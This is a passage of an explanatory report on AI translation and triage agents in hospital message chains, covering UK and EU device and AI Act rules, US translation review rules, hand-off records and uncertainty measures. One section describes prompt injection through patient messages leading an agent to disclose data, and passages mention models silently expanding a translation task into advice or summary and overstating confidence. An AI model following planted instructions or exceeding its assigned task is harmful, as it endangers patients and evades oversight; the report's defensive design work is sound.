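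But none of the nine examples involves translation. Example 2 depends on the reviewer knowing what the patient said, and a nurse who sees an English summary of a Vietnamese message does not know that. A product for this nurse might also fall outside device law, since summarising is still an administrative task, but that would not make her review more effective.

Among products that count as devices, software that gives decisive information for a diagnosis is at least Class IIa, so an independent body has to certify it. Most other software of this kind is Class I, the lowest class. The guidance is not a complete statement of the law. It applies in England, Wales and Scotland but not in Northern Ireland, which follows EU device rules.

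The Royal College of Physicians objected that summarising is less neutral than the guidance implies. A summarising tool has to select what is important enough to include, so the college calls such tools "inference machines". If a doctor makes a diagnosis from the summary, the tool has in effect supported that decision. The college also warned that similar products could face different rules because of how their makers market them.

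Example 7 in the guidance confirms the last point. The product works exactly like the scribe in Example 2, but its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", and this claim alone makes it a medical device. The rule gives makers a reason to describe their products modestly, however clinicians use the output.

The poisoning study by Zhu and colleagues supports the college's main argument, since the models' main weakness was omissions. It is less clear how much protection device status would add. The health service used to require suppliers on its approved list to register as Class I, which makers can do by declaring it themselves. Participants in the MHRA's workshop worried that buyers mistake this registration for a mark of quality.

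Device status does require makers to monitor a product after it goes on sale. Makers of other products have no such duty under the device regulations, so the change may deprive patients of a formal way to find errors that appear only in use. The college expects more of the responsibility for such errors to fall on clinicians and hospitals. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent to hospitals on the same day, largely confirms this by keeping users responsible for reviewing whatever the tool writes.

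### The EU line between preparing and deciding

The EU's AI Act focuses more on how much a system influences a decision about a person. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing claims for public benefits, helping to examine asylum applications and triaging emergency patients. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements such as those on accuracy and human oversight.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be on this list. In the original 2024 wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions. The two that matter most for language tools are that the system performs only a narrow procedural task, or that it prepares for the real assessment. The idea is that such a system does not materially influence the decision.

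ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, one of the act's introductory notes, gives "translation of initial documents" as an example of a preparatory task and treats the possible impact of such tasks as very low. That may be true of a good Spanish translation, but not of one as poor as the Somali machine translations in the Seattle study. An official who relied on such a translation could decide on facts that the applicant never stated. The exemption depends on a task's role in the process, but a task with a minor role can still do great damage if it goes wrong.

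In May 2026 the European Commission published detailed examples in its non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Its *Essential Services* collects the examples that concern public services and emergencies. Several examples match steps in the hospital chain.

| Task | The Commission's example | Status in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | Applications for public assistance in a foreign language | Exempt |
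| Summarise | Medical reports for an official who must also review the relevant information in them | Exempt |
| Choose who handles a case | Naming the office or person that should assess a benefits application | Not a listed use |
| Choose how urgent a case is | Prioritising patients in an emergency department | High-risk |
| Assess and direct a person in crisis | A chatbot that rates the severity and urgency of contacts with emergency mental health services | High-risk |

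The draft separates sorting by responsibility from sorting by urgency. It also allows a system to file visa documents into fixed folders, but not to rank them, hide them or label them "useful" or "less useful". The distinction between responsibility and urgency is workable for benefits offices, but in a hospital the choice of queue also partly determines urgency.

The exemption for summaries assumes that the official checks the relevant information in the full reports before deciding. As with the Home Office's asylum summaries, checking takes up some of the time the tool saves, so a busy office has a reason to treat it as a formality.

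If several components together influence a decision about a person, the draft treats them as one system, and any component that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption. The draft explicitly applies this rule to agentic systems, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by selling the hospital chain as six small programs. The translation step would stay exempt only if it were truly separable and its output did not feed into the urgency decision, but in this chain that decision depends on the translation. Having a person approve the result does not by itself make a system exempt.

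The exemption also excludes any listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk, however minor its task. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as health, behaviour or reliability. Sorting people by age is not necessarily profiling, but assessing how ill a patient is from her message probably is. If so, a router that sets urgency this way could not claim the exemption, even if its supplier described its work as preparatory.

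A router for portal messages may or may not count as emergency triage. The draft's examples involve emergency calls, emergency departments and crisis services, and it leaves software that schedules medical appointments off the list. A portal receives messages about both appointments and emergencies in the same inbox. However, the draft classifies a chatbot that triggers emergency medical services in a medical institution as high-risk, and an agent that tells patients to go to the emergency department is similar. If the router is also a medical device, it may be high-risk under a separate part of the act.

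None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU amended the act in July 2026 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, last updated in October 2026).

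The Commission's draft already reflects the postponement and describes the same four conditions for exemption. It was still a draft in late July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The software company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, so the examples in the table could still change.

### Making a limit hold

A model may not follow a prompt that tells it to "only translate". Disclaimers are weaker still, because they only tell the user what the product is supposed to do. The MHRA wants makers to reduce risk through design first and regards warnings as the weakest measure. The European Commission's draft takes a similar view of terms of service that exclude high-risk uses when the supplier presents the system as suitable for almost anything.

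Stronger limits sit outside the model. Safin and Balta describe how a tool can check each request from the model and reject any that breaks a rule, so that the limit holds whatever the model tries to do. They also rank what an agent can do on five levels:

1. Work only on the text it receives.
2. Use safe local tools, such as a program that finds missing fields in a form.
3. Read outside sources without changing them.
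4. Make changes that staff can easily reverse, such as saving a draft.
5. Make changes that are costly to undo, such as a final submission or a payment.

In the hospital chain, the translator needs only the first level. The router needs the fourth, because it adds a message to a queue. Sending a reply to the patient requires the fifth. The same language model can do all three jobs as separate components with different permissions, so a translator that starts to give advice still cannot send it. The components can still share errors, however. If the model misunderstands *phân* when it translates, it may misunderstand it again when it reads the original to set the urgency.

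Fixed output formats limit what each component can pass on. The router could return only the name of an approved queue and one of four urgency levels, and a simple program would reject anything else. The program could also number the sentences in the patient's message and reject any translation that didn't include a translation for each number. That would catch some of the omissions that readers can't see and make it harder for a summary to pass as a translation.

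The numbering would also cause false alarms, since good translators sometimes merge two sentences. It would miss any error that leaves the sentence in place, such as "My fertiliser has turned black", which has the right number and length. Laban and colleagues found that stronger models tend to corrupt content more often than they delete it, so checks on form will probably catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

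For actions that are hard to undo, Safin and Balta recommend "write staging", in which the agent saves a provisional version and a separate step makes it official. The agent's reply to the woman would wait as a draft until a nurse released it. Staging works only if the hospital's record system can hold drafts, or if someone builds a layer that can. The hospital also has to decide what happens when no nurse opens the draft for an hour.

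A log of which task each component did makes silent task expansion easier to find, but it has to record more than the name of the request. If the agent asks for a translation and the model returns a summary, a log that copies the request's name will still record "translation", and the nurse's screen will show the same heading. The log should therefore keep the input and output of each step, the model version and any action that followed. The screen should use the heading "Translation" only after the text has passed the sentence check.

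The version matters because products change after a hospital has bought them. The MHRA expects makers to reconsider whether a product is a medical device every time they change it. NHS England advises hospitals to get contract terms that let them manage new functions, including when the supplier updates the AI model. Without such terms, a hospital could approve a translation tool in March and find in June that the tool also suggests what to do about the symptoms. In the EU, suppliers that rely on the Article 6(3) exemption must document their reasoning and register the system in a public database before they put it on the market. Hospitals can compare the product with that record.

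Strict limits can also drive people away. Participants in the MHRA's workshop feared that patients would find a tightly restricted health tool less useful and turn to general chatbots with no such limits. A patient whose portal refuses to translate a reply may well paste it into a free app. A hospital should therefore pair each refusal with another way to get help, such as an interpreter's phone number.

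### Strangers' text, private data and the power to act

Some combinations are dangerous regardless of translation quality. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Someone outside the hospital could put instructions in a message, and the agent might follow them. If the agent can also read private records and send messages without approval, it could disclose one patient's data to another person without any step malfunctioning.

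The risk comes from letting the same system read outsiders' text, hold private data and act unsupervised. Removing any one of the three greatly limits the damage. For example, an agent without private data has little to disclose, and one that only writes drafts can't send anything by itself.

A hospital agent has to read text written by outsiders, including patients' messages and the letters they attach from relatives and clinics. The hospital therefore has to limit the agent's other two abilities. Safin and Balta describe a public organisation whose agent read incoming documents, could read case records and sent emails without approval in most cases. Its designers blocked all writes except those for classification and dispatch. Restricting its emails to a fixed list of internal addresses would add a safeguard, because even a misled agent could then email only staff.

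Splitting the chain into components does not solve this if they pass free text to each other. A correct translation turns a hidden instruction in Vietnamese into one in English, and the next component may follow it. A queue name can't carry such an instruction, which is another reason to restrict the router's output to a closed list of queue names.

These limits still allow the shared context that makes combined systems useful. The translator can see this patient's medication list, as long as it cannot access other patients' records and sends its output only to hospital staff.

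## Where a hand-off is required and what it must carry

Permissions can stop an agent from sending a reply, but someone still has to take over the case. Some laws and professional guides already specify when a person must do so. They deal mostly with translation, but their reasoning also applies to the other tasks.

### The US rule on machine translation

The most specific rule is American and applies to hospitals, insurers and other health programmes that receive federal money. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* gives its text, section 92.201 of title 45 of the federal regulations. Under paragraph (c)(3), a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three circumstances:

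- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Meeting one of these conditions is enough, and the message from the woman on a blood thinner does so because accuracy is clearly essential. Nguyen (2026), in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, expects many healthcare documents to meet at least one.

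When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the rule in May 2024, it turned down a request to require review of every machine translation. The rule also doesn't define "critical", so hospitals decide for themselves what counts as critical, as Haynes found in California.

Paragraph (c)(3) contains no exception for emergencies, but HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to health organisations, describes a narrow one. If an ambulance technician must give urgent care and no other language help is available, machine translation may be reasonable while someone finds an interpreter. A qualified translator must still check the translation "as soon as practicable". For translations that need no review, the letter recommends warning patients about possible errors.

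The exception only postpones the review. If the hospital can't reach a Vietnamese interpreter tonight, the nurse can act on the machine translation, but a translator has to check it as soon as one is available. The agent should therefore create two hand-offs at once, an immediate one to the nurse and a later one to the translator. The translator also needs a way to reach the nurse's team, because the woman may already have acted on a mistake in the translation.

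The review requirement was still in the regulations on 20 July 2026. In June, HHS said it would not enforce parts of the 2024 rule that a court had struck down, but those parts concern gender identity, according to LeadingAge's *HHS no longer enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination*.

Another 2026 rule could matter more. It ends HHS's use of disparate impact, meaning the unequal effects of a policy that formally treats everyone alike, as a test of discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). The translation rule falls under a different law, section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, but section 1557 uses Title VI's enforcement powers, so hospitals may come under less pressure to comply with the translation rule.

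In July 2025 the Justice Department encouraged federal agencies to use machine translation in their own work to save costs, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) notes that the government's own guide to translation technology still recommends involving a human translator. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* argues that the Justice Department's memo binds only federal agencies and does not change the duties of organisations that receive federal money.

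California considered a stricter definition in its bill AB 1242, which would have counted machine output as "translation" only if a qualified translator had reviewed and revised it before it reached its audience. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1242* (2026) has a similar condition for interpreting, which live AI interpreting could hardly meet because there is no time to correct speech before the listener hears it. The definitions would have applied only to a new part of the law on language access at the state's health and human services agency, so they would not have bound every hospital.

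The bill did not become law. A Senate committee held it on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1242* (2025), and the two-year session has since ended.

### Deciding by risk before complexity

Guidance for courts is less binding but stricter. *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), a guide from the National Center for State Courts, advises American state courts never to use machine translation in the courtroom, to convey legal or procedural information, or for long and complex exchanges. Staff may use it to direct a visitor to the bathroom, refer someone to a service or get a first idea of what a person needs. Courts may also use it to draft documents that a professional legal translator then reviews. Even directions can be risky, since someone who goes to the wrong courtroom may miss a hearing.

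A simple exchange can become complex halfway through, so Spulak wants courts to write down how staff should recognise when this happens and what they should do next. Records from California show that staff can easily miss the change. *Language Access in California Courts* (Language Access Advocates, 2026) describes a translation app that at least 32 county courts used at counters and self-help centres.

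In one exchange from about December 2021, a visitor seemed to be explaining that a DUI (driving under the influence) offence prevented them from getting a licence for another three months. They typed "diguay", which is how DUI sounds in Spanish, and the app left it untranslated. The clerk apparently missed the point and asked for the licence "by 1:17 this date". The clerk seems to have meant a date, but the app translated 1:17 as a time of day. In another exchange, the app turned DUI into IUD, a contraceptive device.

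The advocates selected these examples to support a complaint, so the examples don't show how often the app failed. They do show why a clerk can't be relied on to notice that a conversation has become a legal one. The app had lost the word that made the question a legal matter, so the clerk saw a routine question about a licence.

The SAFE-AI Task Force, a group from the interpreting field, puts risk at the start of the decision. The model in SAFE-AI Task Force's *Interpreting with Integrity* (2024) works as follows:

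1. Unless the situation is low risk, use a human interpreter.
2. If it is low risk and the content is simple, use AI.
3. If it is low risk but the content is complex, check whether the AI can handle it. Use AI with human oversight if it can, and a human interpreter if it can't.

The flowchart that accompanies these steps is stricter and adds human oversight even when the content is simple.

Assessing risk before complexity makes sense because short, plain sentences can be dangerous. "Take two tablets" is a simple sentence, so it would be left to the AI if complexity were assessed first.

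However, someone has to judge the risk before anyone has translated the words. Staff can do that for a booked appointment, where they know the subject, but not for a portal message in a language that nobody on duty reads. A hospital using this model would have to treat every such message as risky until someone had read it. The model also doesn't account for urgency, so the hospital would send the blood-thinner message to a human interpreter even if none were available until morning.

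### Six points to fix in advance

An agent can be confident and wrong, so some hand-offs should happen every time, not only when its confidence is low. The six points below are inferences from the rules above and from how each task fails. No regulator has adopted the list.

| Point | Why a person must take over | Who that person is |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The patient has to understand what follows from agreeing or refusing, and may need to ask. | The clinician, with a qualified interpreter |
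| Rights, such as a claim for asylum or benefits | People can lose something they did not know they were entitled to. | The responsible official or a lawyer, with a translator |
| A change to medication | A wrong number or a lost "not" can cause harm in text that looks normal. | A prescriber or pharmacist, with a translator for the wording |
| A diagnosis | It is new content, so there is no source text to check it against. | A clinician |
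| A legal deadline | Someone with the wrong date can lose a case by default or face arrest. | Court staff, with a legal translator |
| Any irreversible act, such as a final submission | Nobody can correct it afterwards. | Whoever has authority over that act |

Several rows require two people because few people have both the language skills and the authority to make the decision. A Vietnamese translator can confirm that a reply says "one tablet" but can't decide whether that is the right dose. The US rule requires only the translator, so a hospital could comply and still send an accurate translation of dangerous advice.

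These hand-offs fail if the agent doesn't recognise that it has reached one. The hospital should therefore tie each hand-off to something a simple program can detect, such as a consent form, a dose field or the button that sends a reply. Hand-offs are harder to detect in free text, so incoming messages still need the raise-only rule.

### What the receiver needs

The person who takes over needs enough information to find the agent's mistakes and to act without repeating its work. The record below is for the blood-thinner message. The times are illustrative, and a hospital would have to set its own.

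| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Source text, received 21:40 | "Tôi uống thuốc loãng máu ngày hai viên thay vì một viên. Phân tôi màu đen. Thứ Năm này tôi có nên đến thử máu nữa không?" |
| Full machine translation, not yet reviewed | "I have taken two tablets of my blood thinner a day instead of one. My stool has turned black. Should I still come for my blood test on Thursday?" |
| Other intermediate outputs | Summary: "On a blood thinner, double dose taken. Black stool." Router's rating: triage nurse, now. Draft reply: go to the emergency department. Not sent. |
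| Reason for the transfer | Hard trigger: a blood thinner and a possible sign of bleeding, found in both the Vietnamese and the English. |
| Doubtful terms and gaps | *Phân* can mean stool or fertiliser, and the agent chose stool because of the medicine. She does not give the number of days on the double dose. |
| What she has been told | The standard night message in Vietnamese, sent at 21:41: a nurse will read this, but go to the emergency department now if you are bleeding, have black stool or feel faint. Nothing about her tablets or Thursday. |
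| Who owns the case | The triage nurse, who accepted it at 21:44. Before that, the nurse in charge of the shift. |
| By when | Call her with a telephone interpreter by 21:55. If no interpreter answers, send the approved Vietnamese paragraph on black stool. |
| Later task | A qualified Vietnamese translator checks the translation by 10:00 tomorrow and reports any error to the nurse in charge. |

The nurse can't read the first entry, but the telephone interpreter can if the nurse forwards it. Otherwise, the interpreter would start from the machine's English translation, where an error would be hard to detect.

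The nurse can use the reason for the transfer to decide how to read the rest of the hand-off. Here a fixed rule forced the transfer, so the nurse can begin with the patient. If the agent had escalated because it was unsure of one word, the nurse would begin by checking that word.

The entry on what the woman has been told prevents contradictory advice. If the agent had already told her to keep Thursday's appointment, the nurse would have to withdraw that advice explicitly, because the woman might otherwise take it as permission to wait.

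A record with nine entries is too long to read in an emergency. The screen could show the reason, the translation and the deadline at the top, with the rest one click away. The hospital should still store the whole record. Spulak recommends that courts keep the input and output of translation tools for audits and because they can't judge a complaint about a mistranslation without them.

### What hand-offs between clinicians show

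Hospitals have studied hand-offs between doctors for years, mostly at shift changes. The best-known format, I-PASS, has five parts: illness severity, a patient summary, a list of actions, what might go wrong and how to respond, and a synthesis in which the receiver repeats the essentials back.

Starmer and colleagues introduced the I-PASS hand-off format in nine training programmes for doctors in the United States and Canada. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports that, in their 2014 results, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (harm that better care would have avoided) fell by 30%. The trial compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. Because the hospitals also trained their staff in the method, the reductions cannot be credited to the format alone.

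Later studies mostly confirm that I-PASS improves the hand-off itself. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic hand-offs and found that eight of nine quality measures were still better 18 months after the I-PASS intervention. It found no statistically significant difference in outcomes such as readmissions and urinary tract infections. These events have many causes besides poor hand-offs, so a real benefit would be hard to detect.

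*Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* reports that hand-offs also improved at a teaching hospital in Sudan, despite supply shortages and fragmented information systems. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* raises doubts about how well the format lasts with experienced physicians.

Staff also tend to stop following the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. This is the most encouraging finding for hand-offs between machines, because software can block a transfer until every field has an entry, although it can't ensure that the entries are right.

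Most of I-PASS fits the blood-thinner record. The router's rating gives the severity, and the fallback if no interpreter answers is the contingency plan. The source text and the doubtful terms have no counterpart in I-PASS because doctors on the same ward normally share a language.

The synthesis is the hardest part to transfer. When a nurse repeats the case back to a colleague, the colleague may notice a misunderstanding or remember something that isn't in the notes. An agent has only the text. It could ask the nurse to enter the main problem and the next step, then compare the answer with the record. That would detect that the nurse had opened the wrong message, but not that the translation was bad. If the record mistakenly said "fertiliser", the nurse would repeat the mistake and the answer would still match.

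The I-PASS research is good evidence for using a fixed format and for training the people who receive hand-offs, but it does not show that following the format makes a machine's hand-offs safer.

### An AI that takes the history and then stops

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes Google's test of a system built around such a hand-off. Guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of Google's medical dialogue system, asks patients about their symptoms but may not give them individual advice, including a diagnosis or treatment plan.

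The system has several agents. One converses with the patient by text, another checks its replies for advice specific to the patient, and another writes the case up as a SOAP note, a standard medical format that covers what the patient reports, the findings, an assessment and a plan. A primary care physician then receives the note and a draft message to the patient on a screen called the "clinician cockpit". The physician can edit both and decides what to tell the patient. The review can take place well after the conversation, so one physician can oversee many conversations.

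A randomised, blinded test with patient actors and 60 scenarios compared g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians working under the same restriction: nurse practitioners and physician assistants in one, and primary care physicians in the other. g-AMIE did better than both groups at taking the history, summarising the case and proposing a diagnosis and plan. Decisions after the physician's review were also better when the material came from g-AMIE. Overseeing it took physicians less time than full consultations had taken in earlier work.

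The comparison is probably unfair to the clinicians, as the paper acknowledges, because they don't normally interview patients by text and then withhold their opinion, whereas g-AMIE's developers built it to do that. The result is stronger evidence for this division of work than for any ranking of people and machines.

The study leaves out the hardest parts of a multilingual service. It involved no translation between the patient and the physician, so the physician could judge the material in its original language. It also assigned a reviewer to every case, whereas in a hospital at night the note might sit unread. Delaying review makes oversight efficient for a patient with a sore knee, but could be fatal for one with internal bleeding. A system of this kind needs a deadline for each review and a separate route for emergencies.

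g-AMIE's boundary does carry over to the agent in the hospital chain, which could ask the woman when her stool turned black and whether she feels faint, and pass on her answers without telling her what they mean.

### When nobody takes the case

A hand-off is incomplete until the receiver accepts it. Many systems would count the blood-thinner message as handed off once it appeared in the nurse's queue, but the nurse may be with another patient or off sick. Responsibility should stay with the sender until someone accepts, but an agent can't bear responsibility, so a named person has to be responsible for every case until then. In the record above, that person is the nurse in charge of the shift.

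If the triage nurse doesn't accept within a few minutes, the system should phone the nurse in charge, and then the next person on a list the hospital drew up in advance, rather than send another notification to the same unread queue. If no clinician covers the portal at night, the patient needs to be told in her own language, before she writes, that no one is covering it and what to do in an emergency.

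Sometimes staff are available but refuse the case. The triage nurse thinks a double dose is a matter for the pharmacist, and the pharmacist thinks black stool is a matter for the emergency department. Both refusals may be reasonable, but the woman is still waiting for care. The hospital could require anyone who declines a case to say who should take it instead, and after one refusal it could send the case to someone with the authority to assign it.

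For some languages there may be no interpreter. Haynes quotes a staff member at Contra Costa Health who has seen emergency and maternity patients whose languages the service could not cover, even with a large telephone interpreting company as a fallback. One option is relay interpreting, in which one interpreter works between the patient's language and, say, Spanish, and another between Spanish and English. This adds a step where errors can enter, but both interpreters can ask questions.

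The US rule also allows an untrained adult, or even a child, to interpret temporarily when there is an imminent threat to someone's safety and no qualified interpreter is immediately available. The qualified interpreter who arrives later must confirm or add to the initial interpretation. The nurse should treat a machine translation in a rare language the same way, marking it as unconfirmed and continuing to look for an interpreter after the immediate danger has passed.

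### Does compulsory review leave people with nothing?

The main objection to these hand-offs is that interpreters are scarce, so a rule that requires one may leave people with no help instead of a better translation. The advocates' letter gives examples of this. Staff at a courthouse self-help centre in Pasadena routinely turned people away when no bilingual colleague was free, although they could have offered an interpreter by phone. In Yuba County, an office gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence forms in English and told her to complete them with Google Translate. She still ended up with an unreviewed machine translation, and nobody helped her use it.

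In a survey reported by the SAFE-AI Task Force, only 8% of respondents agreed that a machine interpreter is better than none. This may not fully answer the objection. Users of interpreting seem to have been a minority of respondents, and someone who is bleeding at ten at night might answer differently. On which conversations suit AI, the survey reports answers from 243 users and from as many as 1,819 people who request or provide interpreting. It also began in November 2023, before current models.

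Review can be quick when the reviewer starts from a draft. Before Children's Hospital Los Angeles adopted AI drafts, its interpreters could translate the papers for only about four discharges a day, according to Haynes. Reviewing a draft takes them a few minutes, so families there now get reviewed translations sooner than they used to get any translation. This works because the hospital employs Spanish interpreters and most of its patients speak Spanish, so it would do little for a Khmu speaker at night.

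Warnings are an easier substitute for human review. Nguyen notes that California already requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human has reviewed. But a warning that there may be an error somewhere is of little use to someone who can't read the original.

The US rule requires language help to be timely as well as accurate, so a hospital that holds an urgent message until morning for the sake of accuracy may break the timeliness requirement. At Contra Costa Health, a person must normally check anything the service sends to patients, but clinicians have limited discretion to make exceptions in emergencies, for example to share treatment instructions when no interpreter is available.

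A hospital could make that discretion more precise by letting staff use an unreviewed translation to add care but not to withhold it. The nurse could call the woman in based on the machine's English, but could not use it to tell her to stay at home, change her dose or close the case. If *phân* did mean fertiliser, the woman would make an unnecessary trip to the hospital. That would be a burden, especially without insurance, but much less harmful than untreated bleeding.

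Text that a translator has checked in advance, such as the standard night message and the approved paragraph on black stool, can be sent without waiting. Emergencies tend to call for the same few instructions, and delaying those does the most harm.

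## Measuring how uncertain an output is

The fixed hand-off points apply however confident the agent is, but most of its outputs fall outside them. For those outputs, the agent needs an estimate of how likely each one is to be wrong. The available signals measure this only indirectly, through things that tend to accompany errors, and each signal misses different kinds of error.

### Three kinds of doubt

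Sometimes the source text is ambiguous. Suppose a patient writes, "I took the tablet after the meal and it made me sick." Either the tablet or the meal could be to blame, and even a perfect translator couldn't tell which, so the agent has to ask the patient.

In other cases the text is clear, but the model lacks the knowledge to understand it. A Vietnamese reader knows at once that *phân* means "stool" in the message from the woman on a blood thinner. If the model is uncertain whether it means "stool" or "fertiliser", asking her would waste time, but a medical dictionary, a stronger model or a translator could settle the meaning.

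A request can also be outside the agent's scope. When the woman asks whether to come for her blood test on Thursday, a translation tool should not answer, even if the model would give one answer with 99% confidence. Uncertainty measures can't detect this problem, because the model may not be uncertain. The agent's permitted tasks have to set the limit, and the agent has to pass the question to someone entitled to answer it.

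Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, likewise pair ambiguity with asking for clarification, and missing knowledge with looking the fact up or deferring to someone else. They point out that a single uncertainty score can't show which response is right. In theory, comparing many versions of a model could. The text is ambiguous if every version splits its probability between the same two readings, and knowledge is missing if each version gives a high probability to a different reading. But a hospital has only one version. One workaround they cite is to spell out each possible reading and run the model on each. If the answers differ between readings but not within them, ambiguity is the likely cause.

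### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score ranks outputs well if correct ones tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the outputs it gives 80% confidence are correct. A score can rank outputs well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 99% to every correct translation and 95% to every wrong one. The score ranks the translations perfectly, but a nurse who reads 95% as a one-in-twenty risk of error will trust translations that are always wrong. Conversely, a tool that gives 90% to everything and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help anyone choose which translations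 to check.

To measure calibration, a hospital needs a set of outputs that experts have marked as right or wrong. The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts these outputs into groups by confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over all groups of (share of outputs in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a tool translates 100 messages. Its confidence averages 95% on 60 of them, and 51 of those (85%) are right. Its confidence averages 70% on the other 40, and 28 of those (70%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6%. The result depends partly on how many groups the hospital divides the messages into. Small samples also make the ECE unreliable, since chance could move the accuracy of a group of 60 by about nine points either way.

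The Brier score, which doesn't require grouping the outputs, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong translation with 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the total before averaging, and a correct one adds 0.0025. The score penalises both poor ranking and poor calibration, so it doesn't show which of them caused a bad score.

### The model's own probabilities and claims

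A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate. Suppose it writes "My stool has turned black" with probabilities of 0.99, 0.55, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.99. Their product is 0.50, but the product shrinks as a text gets longer, so developers usually take the geometric average, which here is 0.87. That average is high even though the model came close to choosing another word for "stool". For a nurse, the lowest probability among the medical terms would be more useful.

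These probabilities require no extra computation, but many commercial services don't supply them. They also combine uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about wording, so a model that splits its probability between "stool" and "poo" may appear uncertain when the meaning is clear. A model can also give a high probability to a mistake, particularly when the mistake is a common phrase.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage works with any system and takes only a few extra words. But the percentage is generated text like any other, and models often overstate their confidence, as the chatbots in the psychiatric triage study did.

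*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities in several languages and found a persistent mismatch. It also found signs that training a model to follow instructions can make its stated confidence more orderly while distorting the underlying probabilities. A hospital that has tested one of these signals therefore can't assume that the other will behave the same way.

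### Disagreement between repeated samples

Another approach is to have the model translate the same sentence several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and see whether the results agree. The difficulty is that correct translations can use different words. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deals with this by comparing meanings:

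1. Sample several outputs for the same input.
2. Group the outputs that mean the same thing. A second model usually does this by judging whether each sentence follows from the other.
3. Calculate how widely the outputs are spread across the groups.

In its simplest form, the formula is

Semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of samples in each group and the sum covers all groups. If the system has token probabilities, it can use them to weight the samples instead of counting each one equally.

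Here are five possible translations of the woman's sentence *Phân tôi màu đen*:

| Sample | Translation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | My stool has turned black. | A |
| 2 | My stool is black. | A |
| 3 | My poo is black. | A |
| 4 | My stool is dark. | A or B |
| 5 | My fertiliser is black. | C |

All five wordings differ, so entropy over the wordings would be at its maximum, ln 5 = 1.61. If the grouping model treats "dark" as equivalent to "black", four samples share one meaning and the semantic entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50. If it treats them as different, the samples form groups of three, one and one, and the semantic entropy rises to 0.95. The difference between "dark" and "black" matters to a clinician, but a grouping model without medical knowledge might miss it.

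*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy was consistently better than token-level confidence at finding errors in question answering and longer texts, and describes it as ready to use as a safety gate. Semantic entropy needs more computation, since generating five samples takes five times as much as generating one, and there are then ten pairs of sentences to compare.

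The method also can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, however many samples it draws. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for arbitrary errors, where the model would give a different answer on another attempt. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines an error as self-consistent if the model's standard answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. If the model always mistranslates *phân* as "fertiliser", the semantic entropy is zero, the same as for a perfect translation. Samples from a different model might reveal the error, unless that model has the same gap in its knowledge.

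### Quality estimation and critical errors

Quality estimation usually relies on a separate model trained on translations that experts have rated. The model predicts the rating from the source and the translation. Some versions, such as xCOMET, also mark doubtful words and estimate how serious each error is. The model runs quickly but needs training data for the language in question.

These models were slow to improve at detecting critical errors, such as a lost "not" or a wrong number. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on translated manuals for farm machinery, cites a 2021 competition on detecting such errors at WMT, the main machine translation conference. The best system reached a Matthews correlation of 0.55 from English to German, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In another test, a strong quality estimation model failed to detect when researchers removed negations or replaced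 words with their opposites.

Later results depend heavily on the test. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) ran the same detectors on three sets of English sentences with German translations. The table gives the Matthews correlation for each.

| Detector | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | SynCED-EnDe 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
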